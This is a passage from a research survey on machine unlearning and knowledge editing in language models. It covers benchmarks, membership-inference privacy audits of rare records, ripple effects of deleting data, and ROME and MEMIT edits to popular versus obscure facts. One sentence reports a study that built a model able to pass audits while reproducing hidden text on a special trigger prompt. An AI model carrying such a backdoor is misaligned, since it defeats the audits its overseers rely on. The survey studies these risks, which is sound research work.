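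TOFU scores are also easy to misread. Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 on ROUGE-L before it was trained on the authors and 0.985 afterwards. Because the authors are invented, the first score presumably comes from answers that repeat words from the questions. A model that has completely forgotten an author should therefore score around 0.36, and a score near zero is a sign of damage. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds that the authors resemble one another, so training on only the retained authors can teach a model something about the forgotten ones.

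*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 real people whom models already knew from pretraining, rather than freshly taught facts, and keeps only questions that LLaMA3 8B could answer. To make sure that models would know the targets, it chose the most-viewed people from a list of celebrities, so the benchmark leaves out obscure people by design. It also checked that models had memorized these people's Wikipedia pages better than low-popularity pages.

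The main RWKU tests measured how well unlearning methods removed knowledge of one person at a time from LLaMA3 8B. NPO cut the model's score on questions about the target person from 79.6 to 26.2 out of 100, but it also cut the score on closely related facts from 90.7 to 72.6. Refusal training worked much better on direct questions, where the score fell from 76.4 to 13.4, than on fill-in-the-blank questions, where it fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. With 30 people targeted at once, GA began to make the model collapse.

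Part of RWKU's method may not work for ordinary people. The developer gives the model only a name, and the model generates text about that person to serve as the forget set. GA removed about as much knowledge of celebrities with this text as with their Wikipedia pages, and it did less damage to related facts. A model would probably generate false details about an obscure person, and training it to forget those might leave the real ones untouched. Developers first need to find out what a model has learned about someone. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) measures this for 15 models and 200 individuals.

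It's hard to say whether RWKU overestimates or underestimates how difficult it is to remove facts about ordinary people. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) argues that facts about a public figure are harder to remove cleanly because they connect to many other facts, while facts about a private person have few connections. If so, RWKU makes removal look harder than it would be for most people. But RWKU also guarantees that the model can state each fact before unlearning begins, so a drop in score can show that unlearning had an effect. The model might never have been able to state a private person's phone number, in which case the score would start at zero and couldn't drop.

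Benchmarks for models that handle images have the same gap. Chew and colleagues list eight earlier ones, six of which fine-tune the model on the material it must then unlearn. The other two use pretrained knowledge but cover only 20 real subjects each, and one of them, *PULSE* (2025), uses celebrities that the model already recognized. None of the benchmarks discussed here tests the removal of details about an obscure person that a model learned in pretraining.

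## Privacy audits of unusual records after unlearning

Privacy audits come closer than these benchmarks to the case of an obscure person who asks a company to delete their data. They use real records, such as emails that contain phone numbers, and test whether a model still shows signs of having trained on them after unlearning. Models show more of these signs for unusual records than for ordinary ones, which seems to contradict the finding that rare facts are easier to unlearn.

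### The retraining standard and PrivLeak

The standard for an audit is a model retrained without the forget set. If unlearning worked perfectly, nobody could tell the unlearned model from the retrained one by its behaviour. Auditors usually check this by running the same membership inference test on both models to separate forgotten records from similar records that neither model was trained on. The test's score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random forgotten record as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one.

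Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning books and news articles, turned this comparison into a score called PrivLeak:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

A score of zero means that the test does equally well on both models. In the main study discussed below, a positive score means that traces of the records remain. A negative score means over-forgetting, where the model assigns the records a lower probability than a model that never trained on them. (*MUSE* runs the test in the opposite direction, so its signs are reversed.)

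For example, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on emails had an AUC of 0.533 before any unlearning, and the retrained model had 0.448. PrivLeak was therefore (0.533 − 0.448) / 0.448, or 0.19.

Over-forgetting is also a privacy failure. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that stock refusals and abnormally low probabilities can reveal which data a developer removed. If a model refuses only when a prompt mentions Marta Velin's street, a user can guess that her address was in the training data.

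### Rare area codes in the Enron emails

The main study of unusual records is *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind *Hubble*. It uses about 536,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in these emails, while 484, the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. An auditor who picks records at random will almost never test one like the email containing 484.

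Wei and colleagues compared three conditions. In the random condition, they removed randomly chosen emails that contained phone numbers. In the canary condition, they took the same emails, changed each area code to 484 before training, and removed the altered versions. In the minority condition, they removed real emails with the rarest area codes. "Minority" here means any under-represented group of records, whether or not it corresponds to a group of people.

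They repeated the experiment with rare email domains at Enron and rare judgment years in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on the records for five passes through the data, and limited each unlearning method to about as much computation as ten passes through the forget set. The paper reports six methods, but its tables list seven.

The table gives PrivLeak for the phone-number data under the simplest membership test, which uses only how well the model predicts each record.

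| Method | GPT-2, random | GPT-2, canary | GPT-2, minority | Llama-2, random | Llama-2, canary | Llama-2, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Training on random tokens | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 | −0.242 | −0.084 | −0.055 |
| Retraining the last layers (EUk) | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.057 | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Further training of the last layers (CFk) | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0.057 | 0.236 | 0.168 |
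| GA | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |
| NegGrad+ (a form of GD) | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 | −0.074 | −0.184 | −0.040 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| Langevin | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.033 | 0.180 | 0.104 |

SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's predictions on the forget set and keeps them close on retained data. NegGrad+ had little effect on GPT-2, probably because its settings gave the forget set only 0.1% of the weight in the loss.

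Wei and colleagues conclude that leakage is at least 20% higher for canary and minority records in most cases. They used two other membership tests, one that adjusts for how compressible a text is and another, Min-K%, that uses only a record's least probable tokens. Across all three tests on the phone-number data, leakage was at least 20% higher than in the random condition in 68 of the 84 comparisons.

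All but four of the exceptions come from Llama-2, mostly from runs in which unlearning had severely damaged the model. For example, GA raised Llama-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 9 to more than a billion. PrivLeak is weak evidence of how well such a model forgot particular records. Some of the largest relative increases on Llama-2 also start from very small scores, such as the rise from 0.033 to 0.180 under Langevin unlearning.

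Langevin unlearning, the only method that adds random noise, gave the best balance between leakage and general ability. But it requires noise during both the original training and unlearning, and the noise in the original training accounts for nearly all of the benefit. For GPT-2's minority records, PrivLeak was 0.340 after ordinary training, 0.170 after noisy training and 0.157 after Langevin unlearning. A developer whose model was already trained without noise would therefore miss most of the improvement. The noise also raised GPT-2's perplexity from 12.7 to about 13.9.

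### Where the extra leakage comes from

Much of the difference was already present before unlearning. The original GPT-2 had almost the same AUC on the random and canary records (0.533 and 0.531), but the retrained model had a lower AUC on the canaries (0.414, compared with 0.448 on the random records). A model that hasn't trained on these emails is worse at predicting them when they contain an unexpected area code. Training on the canaries therefore changes the model more, which means they have higher counterfactual memorization, and unlearning has to undo a larger change.

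Unusual records leave a larger trace, but the unlearning methods did not consistently remove a smaller share of it. On GPT-2, GA reduced PrivLeak by 53% for random records, 51% for canaries and 63% for minority records. Retraining the last layers removed a smaller share for unusual records, reducing PrivLeak by 72% for canaries and 64% for minority records, compared with 86% for random records. The results show that more remains after unlearning an unusual record, but not that each part of its trace is harder to remove.

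PrivLeak also exaggerates some of the differences, because it divides by the retrained model's AUC, which was lower for unusual records. After GA, the unlearned GPT-2's AUC was 0.040 higher than the retrained model's on both random and minority records. Dividing by the retrained model's AUCs turns these equal gaps into scores of 0.089 for random records (0.040/0.448) and 0.127 for minority records (0.040/0.315). The gap for canaries was 0.058, so their leakage was higher even without the division.

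The canaries were also less rare than a single Allentown email. All 100 canaries in the GPT-2 experiment had the area code 484, so the model could learn from the whole group that this code was common. Part of the measured trace may come from the shared code and not from any individual email. Giving each canary its own rare code would separate the two effects. All the experiments also used a single random seed, so small differences may not be reliable.

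### Average and worst cases

An audit of random records estimates the average risk, but each person who requests deletion cares about their own record. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors test all three conditions and report the PrivLeak score furthest from zero. That score is still an average over a group of records, so it can hide the worst individual cases.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) test each record separately in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. They train many "shadow" models, some of which learned and then unlearned the record and some of which never saw it, and check which group the audited model resembles more. Against one method based on gradient ascent, the test identified up to 54% of the vulnerable text sequences that the model had unlearned, while wrongly flagging 1% of sequences the model had never seen.

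They also found that vulnerable records were harder to protect when the forget set included ordinary records. They suspect that averaging the updates over a mixed batch makes them too weak to remove the vulnerable records' influence. The canary condition may therefore understate the risk in practice, because it contains only altered records, while real deletion requests would often arrive in mixed batches.

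### How reliable membership tests are

Many published membership tests are weaker than they appear. If the training records are older than the unseen ones, a test can separate them by date without detecting any memorization. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point out that "blind" methods, which never query the model, can beat published tests on the same data. *CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by comparing text used before a fixed point in one training run with text used after it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) instead matches training and unseen text on quality, dates and vocabulary.

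PrivLeak is partly protected against this, because a difference in date or style affects the AUC of both models and largely cancels in the subtraction. But the subtraction requires a retrained model, which is far too expensive for most pretrained systems. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that the results of the Min-K% test can vary a lot with the choice of records.

Even strong membership inference attacks have limited success on ordinary pretraining. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. When each model made a single pass through a typical amount of data for its size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model. Ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter model. Wei and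 colleagues trained for five passes immediately before unlearning, so their records probably left stronger traces than a record seen once in pretraining would.

### Traces and stated facts

Detecting a trace of a record in a model doesn't show that the model can state the facts in it. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts their test most confidently identified as training data had been used in training. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

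The same split appears after unlearning. In *MUSE*, Lee and colleagues applied NPO with a retain term to a model that had trained on the Harry Potter books. The model then scored zero both on reciting the books and on answering questions about them, but PrivLeak still indicated incomplete forgetting, at 31% from the retrained model. (The model had also lost about two-thirds of its score on related material it was meant to keep.)

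On news articles, the same method had the opposite result. PrivLeak indicated severe over-forgetting, but the model still scored 54.6 out of 100 on questions about the articles, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the retrained model. The membership test therefore did not detect that the model could still state much of the content.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that neither measure limits the other. They also built a model that passes the usual audits but reproduces a hidden text when given a special prompt. Such a model requires a dishonest developer, whereas the *MUSE* results came from ordinary unlearning.

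Benchmarks and audits measure different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict with the popularity results. A benchmark such as DUET measures how much a model's answers get worse, and in pretrained models, answers about rare facts got worse faster. An audit measures how much the model still differs from one that never saw the record. Unlearning a private person's phone number could score well on the benchmark and badly in the audit, because the model soon stops stating the number but still predicts the email that contained it unusually well.

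The audited records are atypical as well as infrequent. For example, a model would assign a low probability to an Allentown area code in a Houston email. Hayes and colleagues found that the texts most vulnerable to their test tended to be longer and contain more unusual words.

Repetition can even reverse the order of difficulty. A model retrained without one of the 4,000 pages that list Velin's address could still produce the address, so an unlearned model can output it and still pass an audit of that page.

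### When deletion exposes someone else

Retraining without a person's data protects that person, but it can make other people's data more vulnerable to privacy attacks. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the 5,000 images most exposed to membership inference from a set of 50,000 and retrained the classifiers. Before the removal, membership inference detected 1.5% of training images at a very low false-alarm rate. Afterward, it detected 0.6% of the remaining images, compared with the 0.1% expected if their level of risk had not changed.

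Removing 5,000 random images made almost no difference, so the effect did not come from having less data. Carlini and colleagues also ruled out measurement noise, duplicate images and limited model capacity. They suggest that some images become outliers after more extreme ones are removed. This fits Feldman's account of small groups, in which an image may become more unusual when the few examples similar to it are removed.

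In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in language models. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each in one place, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They extracted addresses with 25,000 fixed prompts, removed those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. The prompts stopped producing addresses after four rounds of removal.

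Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five models retrained without any removals revealed fewer new addresses, so chance variation between training runs doesn't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses were relatively easy for the original model to predict, which suggests that they were already nearly extractable.

Adding data can expose people too. When Borkar and colleagues increased the number of addresses in the training data tenfold, the number of original addresses they could extract rose by up to about 7.5 times. In a separate experiment, some addresses became extractable only after the model trained on later text containing similar names. When the researchers removed that text, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped being extractable.

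The removal experiments used full retraining, the standard auditors use to judge unlearning. A method that matched retraining perfectly would therefore also expose other people's data, and an audit that tested only the forgotten records would miss this. Borkar and colleagues leave open whether approximate methods such as gradient ascent cause the same exposure. Auditors could check by running extraction tests on the retained personal data before and after each batch of deletions.

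## Indirect tests of what remains after unlearning

Most unlearning tests use factual questions about a named person or thing. A model can fail these tests and still use the same knowledge to answer questions in another form. Several research teams have therefore tried indirect questions, and two of their studies provide evidence on whether popular or well-connected knowledge survives unlearning better.

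### What a question by name can miss

How much a model seems to have forgotten can depend heavily on the answer format. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested models that had unlearned 200 famous people. Refusal training lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. GA lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues suggest that GA mainly suppresses particular words. Training may make "1947" less likely after Stephen King's name, but not the letter "A" that stands for 1947 in a list of options. Part of the gap also arises because a model that knew nothing would still give the right letter out of four a probability of about 25%, so the probability has less room to fall.

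Results also depend on whether a model must state facts about a named person or fill in the name missing from a passage about that person. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) tested both, using only items that the original model got right. In one experiment, models were trained only to stop stating facts after the person's name. Mistral-7B then stated the facts in 24% of cases but still supplied the name in 80%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 38% and 55%. Training against explanatory passages as well brought both scores to zero, but it also made the models worse at naming other people.

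A model may also keep related facts from which the forgotten one can be inferred. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, one model seemed to have unlearned that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to Brookfield Place. A second language model could infer the missing fact from these links. When the researchers counted such inferences, their measure of unlearning effectiveness fell by at least 20% in most settings.

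However, indirect questions don't always reveal more remaining knowledge than direct ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questions with six kinds of question that require reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the task-vector method cut accuracy by 59% on direct questions and by 40% on questions that used an alias, while RMU cut it by 22% on direct questions and by 82% on those with an alias. A large drop on indirect questions may mean that the method damaged the model's ability to combine facts rather than removing more of them.

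### Popular and niche people in ShadowBench

Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, applied the description test to popular and niche people. Their benchmark covers people in technology, tennis players and actors. They ranked everyone within their own field:

popularity = 0.5 × page-view rank + 0.3 × reference-count rank + 0.2 × article-length rank

Each rank runs from near 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest. They excluded anyone whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 15 sentences, then kept people from the top and bottom tenths, which left 84 popular and 397 niche people. Even the niche people are much better documented than most private individuals.

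Each question states one fact about a person, with "the subject" in place of the name and pronouns. The model must choose which of four other facts is about the same person. If the subject founded Blue Origin, for example, the right option is the one about the founder of Amazon. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and popularity group as the subject, and from within 25 years of the subject's time, because in earlier versions of the test models used pronouns and dates to eliminate answers. Random guessing would score 25%.

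Maharjan and Liu also ran the questions with the name put back in. The table gives accuracy before any unlearning.

| Group | Qwen3-8B, named | Qwen3-8B, described | Claude Sonnet 4.6, named | Claude Sonnet 4.6, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, popular | 74% | 62% | 99% | 96% |
| Technology, niche | 57% | 57% | 92% | 81% |
| Tennis, popular | 58% | 48% | 93% | 88% |
| Tennis, niche | 57% | 54% | 85% | 79% |
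| Actors, popular | 54% | 44% | 99% | 99% |
| Actors, niche | 40% | 41% | 78% | 62% |

Claude lost the most accuracy on niche people when they were described instead of named, so it knew things about them that it couldn't recall as easily from a description. Naming niche people hardly helped Qwen, even though Qwen scored well above 25%. Maharjan and Liu attribute the small gap to Qwen's sparse knowledge of these people. If that is right, Qwen probably got some answers correct by noticing which facts seemed to belong together.

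They then used NPO, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data, to remove knowledge of individual people from Qwen. Because Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, they could count how often the target's name appeared in that reasoning. For their main target, Elon Musk, they kept only questions that the original model had solved by identifying him, so its accuracy before unlearning was 100% by selection. The table gives the results after unlearning.

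| Field | Popular: accuracy | Popular: name in reasoning | Niche: accuracy | Niche: name in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Actors | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

Maharjan and Liu conclude that the model still identifies popular people and uses their names to find the answer. They argue that for niche people, it keeps direct links between facts that don't depend on the name. They consider these links the worse privacy risk, because a filter that looks for names would miss them.

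There is fairly strong evidence that knowledge about popular people remains after unlearning. When a question described the founder of the Boring Company without naming him, the unlearned model wrote "Elon Musk" in its reasoning. The training questions had all named Musk, so unlearning never directly targeted the step from description to name. Yamashita and colleagues found the same weakness.

Forgotten material in a model's reasoning is not always good evidence of what the weights hold. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) replaced an unlearned model's reasoning with a short neutral phrase and left the weights unchanged. The share of answers containing the forgotten text fell from 60% to 37% in one training run but rose to 100% in another. However, Li and colleagues had trained their models to repeat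 the text while reasoning and supplied its first six tokens in the prompts, help that Qwen did not have with Musk's name.

The claim that direct recall had already disappeared is less well supported. In one NPO run on Musk, a single pass through the data cut the ROUGE score on direct questions from 0.31 to 0.10. But perplexity on the correct answers barely changed (2.5 to 2.8), and ROUGE scores on retained and unrelated questions fell sharply too. The model had probably changed its style of answering before it forgot much about Musk. By the checkpoint used in the table, perplexity on retained material had risen from 3.2 to 466, so this model was also badly damaged.

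### Retained knowledge or good guessing

The niche results appear to come from only three people. The figures for popular people in technology are identical to those for Musk, which suggests that each entry in the table covers one person. Niche people have only about 8 to 11 questions each on average. A score of 62.5% would fit 5 correct answers out of 8, and a score of 90% would fit 9 out of 10.

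Chance is also a poor baseline for questions selected because the original model answered them correctly. A random guess would be right again only 25% of the time, but a systematic guess usually would be. Suppose a question says that the subject designed a programming language, and only one option mentions compilers. A model would probably choose that option both before and after unlearning, even if it had never known anything about the person. The right comparison is a model that never trained on material about the person, which Maharjan and Liu did not include.

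The absence of niche names is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often the original model named niche people. If the selection rule for Musk also applied to them, the original model named them every time and unlearning reduced that to zero, so by this measure unlearning worked far better on niche people than on popular ones. If the rule didn't apply, the model may never have named them even before unlearning.

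In another test, Maharjan and Liu repeated 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly, but told it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63%. This suggests that writing the name helps, although the instruction may also have disrupted the reasoning. The score is close to those for the niche tennis player and actor, so a model can score that well without writing a name. It could silently recognize the person or match related facts. Qwen gained so little from seeing niche names before unlearning that I suspect matching explains much of the niche result.

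### Entanglement and the change of sign

ShadowBench sorts people by popularity, whereas *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* studies entanglement, or how closely a fact is connected to other knowledge. (Maini and colleagues use "knowledge entanglement" differently, for cases where unlearning one thing makes a model forget others.) The paper builds two co-mention graphs, which link entities that appear together in a source text. One has 1,296 entities from the seven Harry Potter books, and the other has 1,550 from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010.

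They scored each prompt by the entities it named:

entanglement = sum over named entities of (mentions in the prompt × 0.85^h)

Here h is the number of links between an entity and the nearest of a chosen set of central entities. If Hermione, Harry and Ron are all central, a prompt that names only Hermione scores 1. Adding Harry and Ron raises the score to 3, and then adding a place one link away raises it to 3.85. The score depends heavily on how many names a prompt contains, so two prompts about the same fact can have very different scores.

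The study compared two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the material before unlearning. WHP ("Who's Harry Potter") trains a model to continue text about the target in generic ways. GA+KL is GA with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's entanglement score and the amount of factual content in the model's reply.

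| Stage | Correlation with factual recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The correlations changed sign under GA+KL for every model on both subjects. They are modest, since even −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

The researchers attribute the reversal to shared parameters. A well-connected fact depends on weights that also support many of the other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent on any of those facts disturbs it too. An isolated fact is affected mainly by its own updates. The connections that made a fact easy to recall would therefore also make it easy to damage. On this account, WHP teaches the model a generic answer but leaves most of the underlying connections in place.

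This is plausible, but the study didn't measure which weights the facts share or how much the updates changed them. Another explanation is that GA+KL teaches the model to respond badly to text that looks like the forget set. A prompt full of Harry Potter names would trigger that response more strongly than one with a single name, even if the facts behind both prompts were equally well connected.

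### A test of the causal claim

To test for a causal effect, the researchers rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts on each subject. They added named entities to the low-scoring prompts and removed them from the high-scoring ones, then compared recall before and after.

| Method | Low-scoring prompts, names added | High-scoring prompts, names removed |
|---|---|---|
| WHP | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.12 |
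| GA+KL | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The changes went in the directions the correlations predicted, and the paper treats this as its main evidence of causation. But the rewrites changed much more than entanglement. One original prompt said that Senator Ted Kennedy had voted against "the bill". The rewrite named the 2003 Medicare act and three senators who had supposedly joined him, including Paul Wellstone, who died in 2002. Another rewrite replaced several named Harry Potter characters with "several students". Extra names give a model more cues, and vague wording changes what counts as a correct reply.

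The scoring makes this problem worse. Language models judged what percentage of each reply was factual, but the published instructions did not include the question or a correct answer. A reply that repeated true details from a longer prompt could therefore score well. This might explain much of the gain under WHP, though not the fall under GA+KL.

The starting scores under GA+KL also conflict with the negative correlation, which would predict lower recall for the high-scoring prompts. Before any rewriting, those prompts had a recall of 0.37, compared with 0.13 for the low-scoring ones. The paper doesn't explain this, and the selected prompts may be unrepresentative. The experiment shows that wording affects what an unlearned model reveals and that the effect can differ between methods, but it doesn't show that a fact's connections cause it to survive or disappear.

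### Algorithm, strength and frequency

The reversal is still a reason not to generalize about popular facts from one unlearning method. In UNLamb, too, whether popular or rare facts were harder to remove from LLaMA depended on the method and, for GD, on its settings.

The strength of unlearning may matter as much as the algorithm. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, GA+KL lowered recall on direct questions by 27 to 42 percentage points, and WHP lowered it by 5 to 30. The two methods might look more alike if researchers compared them at equal levels of forgetting.

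Entanglement also isn't a proxy for exposure count. The two often go together, because people who appear in many texts tend to appear alongside many others. But the entanglement score doesn't count training exposures, and the study didn't compare equally frequent facts with different numbers of connections. Marta Velin's leaked address has 4,000 copies but few links to anything except her, while a little-known senator might appear in only one article that also names fifty colleagues. The shared-parameter account predicts that gradient ascent would damage facts about the senator more than Velin's address, but it makes no prediction about the effect of the 4,000 copies.

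## Editing and updating experiments on popular and obscure facts

Studies of knowledge editing seem to disagree about whether popular or rare facts are harder to edit. Some found that edits to popular facts break more easily, but another found that models remained less accurate on rare facts even after editing. Much of the disagreement arises because some edits replaced a true answer with a false one, while others supplied a true answer that the model might already have known.

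### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

ROME and MEMIT are locate-and-edit methods. They treat certain layers of a model as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is an activation vector that represents the subject, such as France, and a value is a vector from which later layers produce the answer. To change a model's answer for the capital of France to Lyon, they find a value that leads to "Lyon" and then change the weights so that the key for France produces that value.

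Causal tracing helps to choose which layers to edit. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it as three runs of the same prompt. The first run is normal, and the second adds noise to the words that name the subject, which makes the right answer less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal activation from the first run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that activation probably matters for recalling the fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

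ROME changes one layer for one fact. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change across several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives its update for each layer as

Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

W is the current weight matrix, K contains the keys of the edited facts, M contains the values those keys should produce, and C summarizes the keys the layer already handles. If all of these were single numbers, the update would close K²/(C + K²) of the gap between the old value and the new one. With K = 3, it would close 90% when C is 1 and 50% when C is 9. The method therefore makes smaller changes where they would disturb more existing knowledge.

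A successful edit doesn't prove that the method located and overwrote the original fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing results only very weakly predict how well an edit to a given layer will work.

Researchers usually run three tests after an edit, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) defines them as follows:

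- **Efficacy:** the model prefers the new answer to the old one on the original prompt.
- **Generalization:** it also does so when the prompt has different wording.
- **Specificity:** its answers about unrelated facts stay the same.

In the ROME paper, plain fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 100% on efficacy but made the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring facts.

### Benchmarks made of obscure facts

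The two standard editing benchmarks, CounterFact and ZSRE, contain mostly obscure facts. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju et al.) found that many entities in these benchmarks get roughly 100 to 1,000 Wikipedia views a month, while entities in ordinary trivia benchmarks more often get 10,000 to 100,000.

The models also got many of these facts wrong before any editing. Llama-2-7B-chat correctly completed 32% of the CounterFact prompts, or 57% when the prompt included worked examples. With worked examples, GPT-J reached 48% and GPT-2 XL 35%. For 16% of CounterFact items and 43% of ZSRE items, Llama assigned the original answer no higher probability than the replacement. Success on such items is weak evidence that a method can overwrite knowledge, because there was little to overwrite.

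Ma and colleagues then sorted the facts in CounterFact by popularity and edited them with ROME and MEMIT. As popularity rose, editing success fell slightly on the original prompts and much further on reworded ones. With ROME, success on the most popular facts was about 14% below average when ranked by page views, 21% when ranked by links in Wikidata and 9% when ranked by two-step paths between subject and answer. The gaps for MEMIT were 11%, 13% and 7%.

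MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B often failed to remove the original answer. The new answer appeared in almost every reply to the original prompt and in 78% of replies to a reworded one. When the user expressed doubt, 24% of replies contained the new answer and 34% contained the original. These results, which cover facts of all popularity levels, suggest that editing is a poor way to remove private or hazardous information.

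Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models on annotated Wikipedia text, so they could use exact exposure counts instead of page views or links. They tested in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. For example, the prompt contains the claim that the capital of France is Rome, followed by "The capital of France is" for the model to complete.

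The 1-billion-parameter model accepted false answers most readily when the subject and the true answer had appeared together in only 1 to 10 training steps, and less readily when they had appeared together in 100 or more. An early checkpoint, from before strong associations formed, accepted 58% to 78% of edits, depending on the frequency group. Facts were also easier to edit if the model had switched between right and wrong answers on them during training. The resistance of popular facts therefore doesn't depend on how ROME or MEMIT changes the weights.

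### Logical consequences of an edit

Rewording a question tests whether an edit holds for the same fact, but a consistent model would also change other answers that depend on that fact. After an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should list Prince among that person's siblings. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to test such consequences.

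It includes 1,000 edits to random Wikidata facts and 1,000 to facts about popular subjects. A subject counts as popular if its Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. These subjects averaged 7,377 page views a day, compared with 68 for the random ones. Both sets of edits replace a true answer with a false one of the same type. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only follow-up questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows accuracy on the logical consequences of the edits.

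| Method and model | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 53.8% | 5.5% |
| ROME, LLaMA 7B | 54.3% | 22.0% |
| In-context editing, LLaMA 7B | 71.1% | 57.2% |
| In-context editing, GPT-3 | 69.0% | 31.0% |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder to edit because more facts depend on them. The gap between popular and obscure subjects persists with in-context editing of LLaMA, but it is smaller than with ROME.

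The filter may exaggerate the difference. On average, GPT-J could answer 76% of the follow-up questions about popular subjects before editing, but only 34% of those about random subjects, so the questions that remained for obscure subjects may have been the easiest to guess, both before and after the edit.

After an edit, models were better at keeping a popular subject's other correct answers, such as Prince's existing siblings, than an obscure subject's, though this test had only about one question for every two edits. When a question used another name for the subject, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. An edit to a popular fact can therefore carry over to an alias and still have almost no effect on the facts that follow from it.

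### What later methods have changed

Newer methods try to make edits more robust or less damaging. *CaseEdit* (2025) uses null-space editing, which restricts weight changes to directions that should leave a set of protected facts unaffected. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) steers a model's activations and tests the results on popular RippleEdits subjects and with Ma and colleagues' doubting prompts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* repeats a ROME edit in several layers so that the model can use the new fact in two-step questions. The paper stopped at six layers because the edited model began to show clear language failures.

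Long sequences of edits are also risky. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive edits with ROME or MEMIT increasingly affected other facts. MEMIT caused a more gradual decline, but its edits did not always succeed.

Many of these studies use only popular subjects. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) chose them mainly to keep a model's ignorance of the subject from distorting the results. This makes sense for studying reasoning, but a test without obscure subjects can't show whether popularity matters. Edits to popular subjects can also fail for reasons unrelated to popularity. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that a version of MEMIT often failed even the basic check on popular RippleEdits subjects, because most of the names had several tokens.

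### Rare biomedical facts

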